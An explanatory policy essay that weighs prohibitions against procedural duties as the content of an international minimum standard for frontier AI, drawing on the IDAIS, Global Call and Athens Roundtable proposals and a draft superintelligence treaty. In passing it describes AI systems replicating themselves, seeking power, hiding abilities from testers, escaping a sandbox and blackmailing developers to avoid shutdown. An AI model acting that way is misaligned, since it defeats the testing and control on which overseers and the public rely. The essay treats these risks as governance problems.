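# Red lines or process duties as the content of an international minimum standard for AI

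## What an international minimum standard for AI could contain

An international minimum standard for AI, or international floor, is a set of rules that every participating state would apply to AI developers, with each state free to be stricter. Most proposals aim at frontier developers, the organizations that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. People who want a floor disagree about what it should contain. Some would forbid certain things, such as AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, or autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other machines and keeps itself running without human approval. Others would require developers to follow procedures, such as publishing a safety policy, testing each model, letting outsiders examine the tests, and reporting serious incidents.

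### Why states want a floor

Developers in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest models. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the rules of twenty other jurisdictions, including the European Union. They define AI middle powers as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have influence as markets, rule-makers or negotiators. These governments have to deal with models built by foreign companies, and they can neither license nor tax those companies. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on choices about training data and safety tuning that a developer makes in one country, but people can generate the images anywhere the model is available. The same is true of help with a cyberattack or a pathogen,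 whose victims may live in a country that has never dealt with the developer.

Competition is another motive for an international minimum standard. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) warns that a company or country with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind them. Governments and companies have both used this concern to argue against regulating at all, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. Vice President Vance told the 2025 Paris AI summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and OpenAI warned American officials that year that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In 2023, Reuters reported OpenAI's chief executive as saying that the company might leave the European Union if its rules were too strict. In September 2026, the US adviser Michael Kratsios was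 pushing for lighter AI regulation at the G20, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*.

Abiri rejects the argument that a country loses by regulating alone. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months, so a lead gained through lax rules soon disappears. Abiri also holds that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. This claim is shakier, since much of the research on regulation and innovation, as Abiri acknowledges, concerns environmental rules, and frontier AI may not respond to regulation as car manufacturing does. If Abiri is right, a state could regulate alone and lose little. But a government that believes it would lose firms will hold back even if it is mistaken, and a common rule removes that reason.

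One large market's law can sometimes set an international minimum standard without a treaty. Companies rebuilt their data systems to meet the EU's data protection law and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else. Schwab and colleagues report opposing views on whether AI law can spread in the same way. Christoph (2026) doubts it, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere while giving European customers full documentation and others the minimum. Iradukunda (2025) had argued that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that a separate model for each market would cost too much. Both could be right, because a developer can supply documentation only where the law requires it, but a change to the model affects every market where that model is sold. The case for an international minimum standard is therefore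 stronger for documentation duties than for rules that change the model.

### Red lines and process duties

A red line is an agreed prohibition on an AI use, capability or outcome that the parties judge unacceptable under any circumstances, which is roughly how the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal to governments, uses the term. Schwab and colleagues sort prohibitions by their target:

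- A use prohibition forbids something that people or organisations do with an AI system, such as mass surveillance of public spaces, whatever else the system can do.
- A capability red line concerns what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone has used it that way.
- An outcome prohibition names a harmful result, and nobody breaches it until that result occurs.

What a red line prohibits largely determines how to enforce it. Prohibiting a capability requires testing for it before release, prohibiting a use requires policing conduct, and prohibiting an outcome depends on incident reports and on liability after the harm.

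Advocates of red lines often use a simpler division, between harmful uses by humans and harmful behaviour by AI systems. It appears in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) and in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a September 2025 post by campaigners on the OECD's AI policy site. Under the campaigners' behavioural red line on biological weapons, a system must refuse every request for help, even from a user who tries to trick it. This is close to a capability red line, but not the same. A model that has detailed knowledge of how to weaponise a pathogen but reliably refuses to share it would satisfy a rule about behaviour, but it would fail a rule about capability if testers removed its refusals first. Drafters would have to choose between the two kinds of rule, and the choice matters most for models that anyone can download, because users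 can remove the refusals themselves.

A process duty is an obligation to carry out a procedure, whatever the procedure finds. The most basic is a duty to have a safety framework, a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Evaluation duties require measurements of what a model does. These include red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to make it fail, and tests of uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools. Outside assessment requires an auditor or certifier to check the developer's claims. It is a form of verification, in which someone other than the party bound by an obligation checks that it is being met.

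According to Schwab and colleagues, a reporting duty has four parts: a body to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. Without a deadline, it is never clear that a developer has failed to report.

Process duties can set exact dates and still be vague about what developers must do. The EU's AI Act, California's law on frontier AI (SB 53) and the voluntary commitments that developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for assessments of large-scale risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that all three largely leave the methods open. The EU's code of practice asks for "state of the art" methods but does not define them. Two developers could therefore both comply while doing very different amounts of work.

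A conditional prohibition combines elements of red lines and process duties. It bans a developer from going ahead unless stated safeguards or approvals are in place, and it usually takes effect when an AI system reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold.

### Obligations of result and of conduct

The distinction between red lines and process duties seems to correspond to an older one in international law, between obligations of result and obligations of conduct. A state breaches an obligation of result if it fails to bring about the required outcome. An obligation of conduct requires a state to use all the means at its disposal towards a goal, and a state that does so is not in breach even if it misses the goal. The United Nations' International Court of Justice relied on both kinds of obligation in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

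The distinction between red lines and process duties does not match the Court's distinction between obligations of result and obligations of conduct. The duty to prevent significant environmental harm sounds like a ban on an outcome, but the Court treats it as an obligation of conduct because no state can promise to succeed whatever the circumstances. The duties to publish national emissions inventories and to send information to the other parties sound like process, but the Court classes them as obligations of result, since a state either has or has not published its inventory.

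The Court also rejected the idea that one type of obligation is automatically more onerous than the other, and it described the line between them as not necessarily impermeable. Where a treaty sets an obligation of result to adopt climate policies, the policies must be able to achieve the required goal, so a state does not comply by adopting one as a mere formality. If judges read an AI treaty the same way, a state that had promised effective safety frameworks could not comply by passing a law that accepts a brief statement of good intentions from each developer.

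Treaties bind states, but private companies build most frontier models, which further complicates an international standard. Deep-sea mining has a similar structure, with private contractors working under the sponsorship of a state. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained that treaty rules reach the contractor through the sponsoring state's domestic law. The state's duty "to ensure" that the contractor complies is a duty of conduct, so the state answers for its own lack of effort but not for every violation by the contractor. The Chamber expected more diligence for riskier activities and noted that measures that once sufficed may fall short as scientific knowledge grows.

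Under an AI treaty with the same wording, a developer could break an absolute ban in national law without its home state breaching the treaty, provided the state had legislated and supervised with care. Negotiators who want a stricter duty can place an obligation of result on the state, such as having a named offence in national law by a fixed date.

### One risk in five clauses

The table gives illustrative wordings of clauses that address one risk, that a person without specialist training uses a frontier model to get help with a biological weapon. The third column lists the people and companies subject to each clause, assuming participating states have written it into national law.

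| Type of clause | Possible wording | Whom it binds | What breaches it | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use prohibition | No person may use an AI system to develop or acquire a biological weapon. | Users | Using a system for that purpose, even without success | Chat logs, purchase records, laboratory materials, testimony |
| Capability red line | No developer may build or release a model that gives non-specialists substantial uplift towards a biological weapon. | Developers | The existence of a model with that ability, before any misuse | Trials that compare people who have the model with people who have only other tools |
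| Outcome prohibition | No developer may allow its model to contribute materially to a biological attack. | Developers | An attack to which the model contributed | Forensic findings, plus records that tie the attacker's work to the model |
| Conditional prohibition | No developer may release a model above a set uplift threshold until an independent assessor has approved its safeguards. | Developers | Release above the threshold without approval | A test result, a release date and the lack of a valid approval |
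| Process duty | Before each release, a frontier developer must test for biological uplift by a published method and send the results to the national authority. | Frontier developers | Release without the test or without the results | Missing, late or incomplete records |

The state also has its own duty for each row of the table. The evidence against a state would be different, such as the lack of a relevant law, an inspectorate without staff, or warnings that officials ignored.

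The same conduct can breach one clause and comply with another. Suppose a developer trains a model that gives large uplift, tests it properly, sends the alarming results to the authority and releases the model without an assessor's approval. Nobody misuses it. The developer has breached the capability red line and the conditional prohibition but has fully complied with the process duty. A developer that releases a harmless model without testing it breaches only the process duty. A would-be poisoner who asks a weak chatbot for help and gets nothing useful breaches only the use prohibition.

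The outcome prohibition has the clearest trigger, but it applies only after the harm has occurred. The campaigners' post on the OECD site makes the general objection that penalties after the fact cannot deter behaviour leading to an irreversible loss of human control. A pandemic would also be hard to reverse. The capability red line and the conditional prohibition apply earlier, but they require deciding how much uplift counts as substantial and how to measure it.

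Existing proposals need further drafting before they could serve as treaty text. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of AI scientists, agreed a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". This capability red line applies to AI systems, which a treaty cannot bind, so drafters would have to rewrite it as a duty on developers or states. IDAIS also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. The regulator would no longer need to prove that a model is dangerous, because a developer without a convincing demonstration could not go ahead. In practice, a capability red line with that burden of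 proof works much like a conditional prohibition, with proof of safety as the condition.

Governments address the same risk in incompatible ways. Schwab and colleagues found four treatments of loss of control, meaning AI that people cannot reliably correct or shut down. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans. The Australian state of New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and for real-time kill switches. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions. The EU's code of practice requires developers not to proceed in some circumstances. No two share a threshold or a trigger, so negotiators could not derive a common rule from what they have in common.

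### Three measures of broad agreement

"Broader agreement" on a rule can mean that more states accept it, that it covers a larger share of frontier developers, or that it has more legal force. A rule that does better on one of these measures can do worse on another.

A text signed by more states can cover fewer developers. Suppose there are ten frontier developers, six in country A, three in country B and one in country C. If 150 states, including C but neither A nor B, sign a text on developers based in their territory, it covers one developer. If A and B then sign a separate text with the same scope, it covers nine developers with two signatories.

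Legal force changes the comparison again. If the 150 states have signed a treaty that obliges them to legislate, while A and B have only issued a joint declaration, then binding rules cover one developer and a political promise covers nine. Even then, a treaty can bind a state without any developer ever facing a penalty.

A count of signatories to AI agreements can be ambiguous because it may measure acceptance by states or by companies. Jackson and colleagues record that at the Seoul summit, 27 nations and the EU signed a ministerial statement, and 16 AI developers signed a separate set of commitments.

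Coverage also depends on what makes a developer subject to a rule. If the 150 invented states applied their text to every developer that sells in their markets, and eight of the ten developers sold there, the text would cover eight developers instead of one, even if neither A nor B signed. IDAIS made a related proposal that access to global markets should depend on whether an international audit finds that a country's domestic regulation meets the global standard. The threat of losing market access works only if those markets are worth more to a developer than the freedom it would give up by complying.

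## The case for agreeing on prohibitions

Support for AI red lines has centred on two documents. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West drew up a short list of prohibitions in Beijing. In September 2025, a coalition of non-profit organisations asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but left the choice of red lines to negotiators.

### Five red lines from Beijing

The Beijing list came out of the second IDAIS meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of computer science's Turing Award, among the participants. The governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield also took part. On the second day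 the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to FAR.AI.

IDAIS proposed five red lines and described the list as incomplete:

- Replication or improvement: an AI system must not be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
- Power seeking: no AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
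- Weapons: no AI system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that do major financial damage or comparable harm.
- Deception: an AI system must not be capable of consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

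Enforcing the other four lines depends on the line on deception. If a model can hide its abilities during testing, a regulator cannot learn from the tests whether it has crossed any of them. The line on power seeking is unusual because it concerns what a system does, so a system that could gather power but never tried to would comply. The line on replication is a conditional prohibition, because it allows replication with human approval.

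The scientists also proposed measures to support the list. Governments would register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, so that they could identify the most advanced AI in their territory and stop its distribution. Researchers would develop tests for each line before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing it. Developers could meet their burden of proof with experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. IDAIS also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Registration and testing are process duties, so even this list of prohibitions depended on procedures to enforce it.

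### The Global Call

The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley ran the campaign. According to its press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed. The campaign now reports more than 300 people and 90 organisations. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer signed as individuals. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed as an organisation, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

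The text warns that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities, and asks governments for "clear and verifiable red lines" with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. In its own roadmap, the campaign aimed for something more modest by that deadline, either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states launching them. A binding treaty would come later even if everything went to plan.

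That treaty would list prohibitions, set out verification methods that auditors can check, and create an independent body to oversee it. National governments would license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. The campaigners also suggest an international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new body would write common audit methods and check systems from any company or country.

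The website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives ten examples of red lines, though the call itself endorses no specific one. Six are about uses of AI, including handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and AI that passes itself off as human. The other four are about the behaviour of AI systems and cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, unauthorised self-replication, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down.

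Several examples do not fit their categories. A ban on mass manipulation is listed as a rule about use, but it covers only systems more persuasive than human experts, so someone has to measure that capability before the ban can apply. The example on children's safety includes impact assessments before release and monitoring afterwards, which are process duties. The cyber example is listed as a behaviour of AI, but it prohibits "uncontrolled release", which is something a developer does.

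This breadth has probably helped the campaign collect signatures, since a person worried about surveillance and a person worried about losing control of AI can sign the same text. The signatures are therefore evidence of support for having red lines, but little evidence of support for any particular one.

### Agreement on domains

In the six months after the launch, the campaign held six workshops in five countries. It reports that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at each one. "Independently" is an overstatement, because the campaign convened all six workshops and invited people to discuss red lines.

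One of the six was a closed session at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law, which met in London on 4 December 2025. It brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from frontier AI companies and national AI safety institutes. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the discussion and groups it into seven domains. The table compares these domains with the Beijing list and with the six areas from the campaign's workshops.

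| Domain | IDAIS, Beijing | Campaign workshops | Athens Roundtable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, in three of its five lines | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | No | Yes | Yes, in one domain with children's safety |
| Children's safety | No | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Yes | Yes |
| Control of critical infrastructure | No | No | Yes |
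| Human rights and justice | No | No | Yes |

Agreeing that a domain matters is much easier than agreeing on a rule for it. The Future Society states that the red lines in its report gathered notable support but "do not represent full consensus among participants". Participants found obstacles in every domain except cyberattacks and human rights, and The Future Society warns elsewhere in the report that non-democratic states and weak enforcement would limit rules based on human rights. On loss of control, some participants pointed out that AI systems already help to improve other AI systems, so any cut-off would look arbitrary. On children's safety, some wanted strict bans while others feared restricting children's access to information. On critical infrastructure, governments might refuse limits that slow their economies.

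Participants reached "strong consensus" on making independent testing before release mandatory. This is a process duty, and it had clearer support than any of the prohibitions the session was held to discuss. Participants also broadly agreed that states should not wait for an ambitious treaty. They preferred to build red lines into public procurement, financing and sector rules, and to write model laws that each country could adapt.

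### Irreversible harm

The case for prohibitions has four premises: some harms are irreversible, rival states share an interest in avoiding those harms, a short list of bans is the minimum that states can agree on, and a clear ban attaches more stigma to violations and binds more firmly than a procedure does.

Societies usually regulate a technology after seeing what goes wrong with it, but this does not work when the harm is irreversible. In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the campaigners compare AI with nuclear power. Before starting up a reactor, its operator must show that it is extremely unlikely to fail, even if no one yet knows how to design a reactor that safe. They argue that the required level of safety should depend on what people need for their protection, regardless of what developers can currently achieve.

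But red lines may prohibit far more than their supporters advertise. The campaigners ask whether developers can prove that their systems will stay within a red line, and for many current language models they answer, "probably they cannot." If developers carry the burden of proof, they could not release many existing products, including some that would never have caused a catastrophe. A government that had agreed to a short list of extreme cases might find that it had agreed to something close to a moratorium. The campaigners accept this, and think developers who cannot prove safety should design new systems whose safety they can verify. Their position is consistent, but it makes the minimum standard much more demanding than a "lowest common denominator."

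Timing is a separate difficulty. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the researchers interviewed were divided over red lines for AI that does AI research on its own. One warned that lines set too early could handicap beneficial development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for setting limits early anyway, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous and a limit that comes too late may be useless.

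The argument for early limits is persuasive only for irreversible harms. Social scoring and undisclosed impersonation, both on the campaign's list, do serious damage, but a government can ban them after seeing how they work in practice. The argument therefore supports a shorter list than the campaign's.

### Rivals with a common interest

In 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, which is the campaigners' best evidence that rivals can agree. The campaign also cites Cold War weapons treaties. It counts US Vice President Vance among the leaders who have voiced support for binding guardrails, although he warned in Paris against excessive regulation.

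Two states can both want to avoid an AI catastrophe and still race in ways that make one more likely. Suppose a government values leadership in AI at 10 units and the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000, and its rival has already stopped racing. If racing on alone adds half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is 5 units and the government gains by racing. If it adds five points, the expected loss is 50 units and the government does better by stopping too. In the low-risk case, each side has a reason to break an agreement even if the other complies, so a treaty would need strong penalties. In the high-risk case, each side mainly needs assurance that the other has stopped, which verification can provide.

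Governments seem to be closer to the low-risk case. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development. They add that an American pause alone would achieve little, because the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The Athens participants expected governments to claim national security exemptions by arguing that they must win the AI race. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would find the political will if they understood the danger. That reply depends on persuading governments of the size of the risk, because a shared interest will not produce a treaty if one side does not recognise it.

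### The lowest common denominator

The campaigners call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Autonomous weapons, which are on the campaign's list of areas of convergence, are evidence against this claim. States have discussed them at the UN since 2014 without agreeing on a ban, and *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) describes states as still widely divided over what to prohibit. The same paper notes that states agreed on high-level principles in 2019, and takes this as a sign that they can make progress step by step.

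The list also tends to grow, and each addition gives some state a reason to refuse. IDAIS proposed five lines, the campaign gives ten examples, and the Athens report contains eighteen, some of which overlap. The eighteen include a ban on AI systems that update themselves in real time and a right to challenge AI decisions.

Negotiators could keep only the domains that all three lists share, namely weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Weapons look the most promising, because treaties already prohibit biological and chemical weapons. Several Athens participants wanted courts and treaty bodies to apply those treaties to AI, since a new negotiation might produce something weaker. No obstacles are listed for cyberattacks, but this may only mean that the Athens group discussed them less.

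The prohibitions that states accept most readily are often not the ones that the argument from irreversible harm supports. Irreversible harm is a reason to limit what AI systems can do, but Schwab and colleagues found that middle powers with prohibitions on general-purpose AI mostly restrict how people use it. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, which are also uses. Nuclear command is an exception, but a rule about it binds armed forces and would hardly affect frontier developers.

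Starting with fewer states can also make agreement easier. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took this approach in *HRC63* (Türk, 2026), his speech opening a session of the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026. He asked "countries hosting AI and those involved in its supply chains" to agree on red lines. He called this a minimum, and also asked for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. A pact among these countries could cover most frontier developers with few signatures, but it would need both the United States and China.

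Türk shared the concern that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and said that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, is "too powerful". Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, connects the first example to an incident in July, when OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, and reached the AI platform Hugging Face. In the speech, Türk did not name a system or propose wording for any red line on frontier models, but did back an urgent ban on weapons that kill without human involvement. Türk cited reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the month before.

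### Stigma and clarity

A ban is easier to understand than a procedure. Voters and journalists can see what is wrong with an AI that helps to build a biological weapon, while a late evaluation report will outrage few people. Simple limits can also attract support. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits from its $200 million contract with the US Department of War, one on domestic mass surveillance and one on fully autonomous weapons. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter urging their companies to keep the same limits.

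Clear limits can also leave less room for excuses. A former researcher at a frontier lab, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule is crude because it cannot take account of circumstances, but that also makes it harder for a company to argue its way around the rule.

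This advantage exists only if outsiders can tell when someone has crossed the line. Many Athens participants feared that red lines would stay purely symbolic without technical verification. Another interviewed researcher argued that the more concrete a line is, the further it gets from the abstract danger that motivated it, so a drafter may have to give up some relevance for clarity. Anthropic's refusal concerned two uses that it could write into a contract, so it is weaker evidence about red lines on capabilities, which a developer may not know its own model has.

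In response, the campaign proposes combining the ban with verification and an independent body. It also points to the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, which coalitions of smaller states concluded without the largest military powers. Such treaties may stigmatize what they ban even in states that don't join, but an AI treaty without the home states of frontier developers could fail to directly cover most of those developers.

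### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues take the argument for prohibition furthest. Their draft, published in November 2025, would bar states from developing artificial superintelligence or allowing anyone in their territory to do so. It defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". They write that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and they argue that no government would accept such a risk from any other technology.

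A ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to apply, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testing the finished model could be too late. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they use computing power as a substitute because inspectors can measure it in advance. They count the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run requires:

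- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty prohibits new training runs.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and must use methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers may train freely.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist. The main ceiling is deliberately low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

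To enforce the limits, states would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the main ban.

Research would gradually defeat this arrangement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. On that trend, the requirement for a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 10²² in a little over four years, because 3 to the power of 4.2 is about 100. By then, anyone with 16 chips could legally train an equally capable model in a week. A single breakthrough could shorten this further. By the same measure, the transformer, the design behind today's language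 models, provided about two years' worth of progress on its own.

For this reason the draft also restricts research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Governments would check compliance through whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores further options, such as capping computer code at 5% of a model's training data and requiring models to score low on tests of AI research ability. There is a precedent in American law on nuclear weapons, which classifies information about their design from the moment someone produces it.

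Capabilities still matter under the draft. Its technical body could pause an approved training run if the model showed worrying capabilities, and could lower the limits on computing power as algorithms improved.

The drawbacks are large, and Scher and colleagues list many of them. The world would give up useful AI, and governments would gain powers to track chips and researchers that they could abuse. They reply that superintelligence in the hands of one company or government would concentrate power far more dangerously. This defence is strong for readers who think superintelligence is both near and likely to escape control. Readers who doubt either point are being asked to accept definite drawbacks, possibly for decades, to prevent a harm that might never happen.

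The draft also depends on states acting early. If, before the treaty takes effect, developers train AI that can largely automate AI research, states would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require more intrusive inspection. Scher and colleagues accept that the full agreement is not politically possible yet, and propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

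## The case for agreeing on procedures

Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency because states are not ready for a ban. Others want an international floor of process duties only, with no list of things AI may never do.

### Who wants a procedural floor

OpenAI comes close to this position. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, names three core elements for a common standard: a documented safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane argues that American states can create a national standard by passing matching laws, and that the United States can then promote that standard abroad.

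The British government wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its 2027 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for the compact. Two are procedural. Developers would tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how developers manage those risks. The other two describe results, such as AI that does what people want and that people can correct when it goes wrong.

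In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind co-founder Hassabis proposes an American standards body, funded mostly by industry, to which developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. He hopes it will become a starting point for international standards.

Few of these advocates want procedures alone forever. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market, which is a conditional prohibition. These advocates therefore disagree with campaigners for red lines largely about what states should agree on first.

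### Rules written too early

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why the company initially asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected dangerous models but did not know what form the dangers would take, how to test for them or what would reduce them. Amodei argues that a law written then could easily have imposed pointless work and missed the largest risks. He has seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary policies. The least important requirements on a fixed list can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can correct such a list much faster than a legislature can.

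One example is autonomous replication, a common candidate for a red line. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated this ability as a trigger for stricter safeguards, partly because the company wanted some threshold in place while it learned more. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company turned the trigger into a "checkpoint" for further testing. It had concluded that replication at the levels it first considered did not call for those safeguards. States would have found it much harder to amend a treaty that had copied the 2023 threshold. A critic could answer that Anthropic was simply relaxing its own limit.

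The argument that knowledge will change is weaker against prohibitions that name a harm. Nobody expects help with a biological weapon to become acceptable, but views will change on how to test for it, how much uplift counts and which safeguards work. Negotiators could settle the prohibition and leave those details to a technical body. Hassabis suggests that his proposed standards body update its tests about every quarter.

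### Evidence for later limits

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe a circular problem in which opponents of AI laws often ask for evidence of harm first, but AI companies hold much of that evidence and fund much of the research. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Past experience can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine times before the disaster of 1986. Casper and colleagues conclude that regulation should first help people find, study and debate risks. They propose 15 goals of this kind, and think governments, including those of China, the EU and the United States, have substantial room to pursue them.

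Different procedures produce different evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends disclosure, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection to reveal information that developers now keep to themselves, and incident reporting to gather evidence of harms that have already happened.

Procedures may also produce more honest evidence than prohibitions. If a bad test result forces a developer to stop, the developer has a reason not to find one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, report that Anthropic used this argument when it loosened its policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have meant costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A duty only to report removes much of that incentive, although the developer still has a reputation to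 protect. Independent testing is another solution, because the developer no longer decides the result, and it can be combined with a prohibition.

Good evidence does not guarantee that governments will act on it. Anthropic had hoped that its findings about dangerous capabilities would persuade other companies and governments to respond, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that this mostly did not happen, partly because the findings were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

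Governments reacted faster once the danger was obvious. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), fears about hacking led the US government to intervene twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, and officials improvised both times. Two interventions are a small sample, but they suggest that evidence may lead governments to set limits only once a danger is obvious, which could be too late to prevent irreversible harms.

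### What developers and states would accept

Frontier developers already follow many of these procedures. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them in 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that most frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, advanced hacking and autonomous behaviour. They differ in how they define dangerous levels, how often developers test, and what developers promise to do about a dangerous model. Some provide for deleting the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), while others provide only for pausing development.

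A common floor could narrow these differences while requiring little change from companies that already comply. It could also lock in whatever standard the companies chose for themselves. For comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Companies also do not always keep their voluntary promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which they did best on measures such as watermarking AI content and worst on protecting model weights.

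A duty to test and report appeals to governments because it leaves their own AI industries intact and does not require them to give up a capability they consider strategic. Agreement could also grow out of technical work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, could agree on the best steps for each kind of evaluation. If each state then wrote those steps into domestic law, the result would be an international standard.

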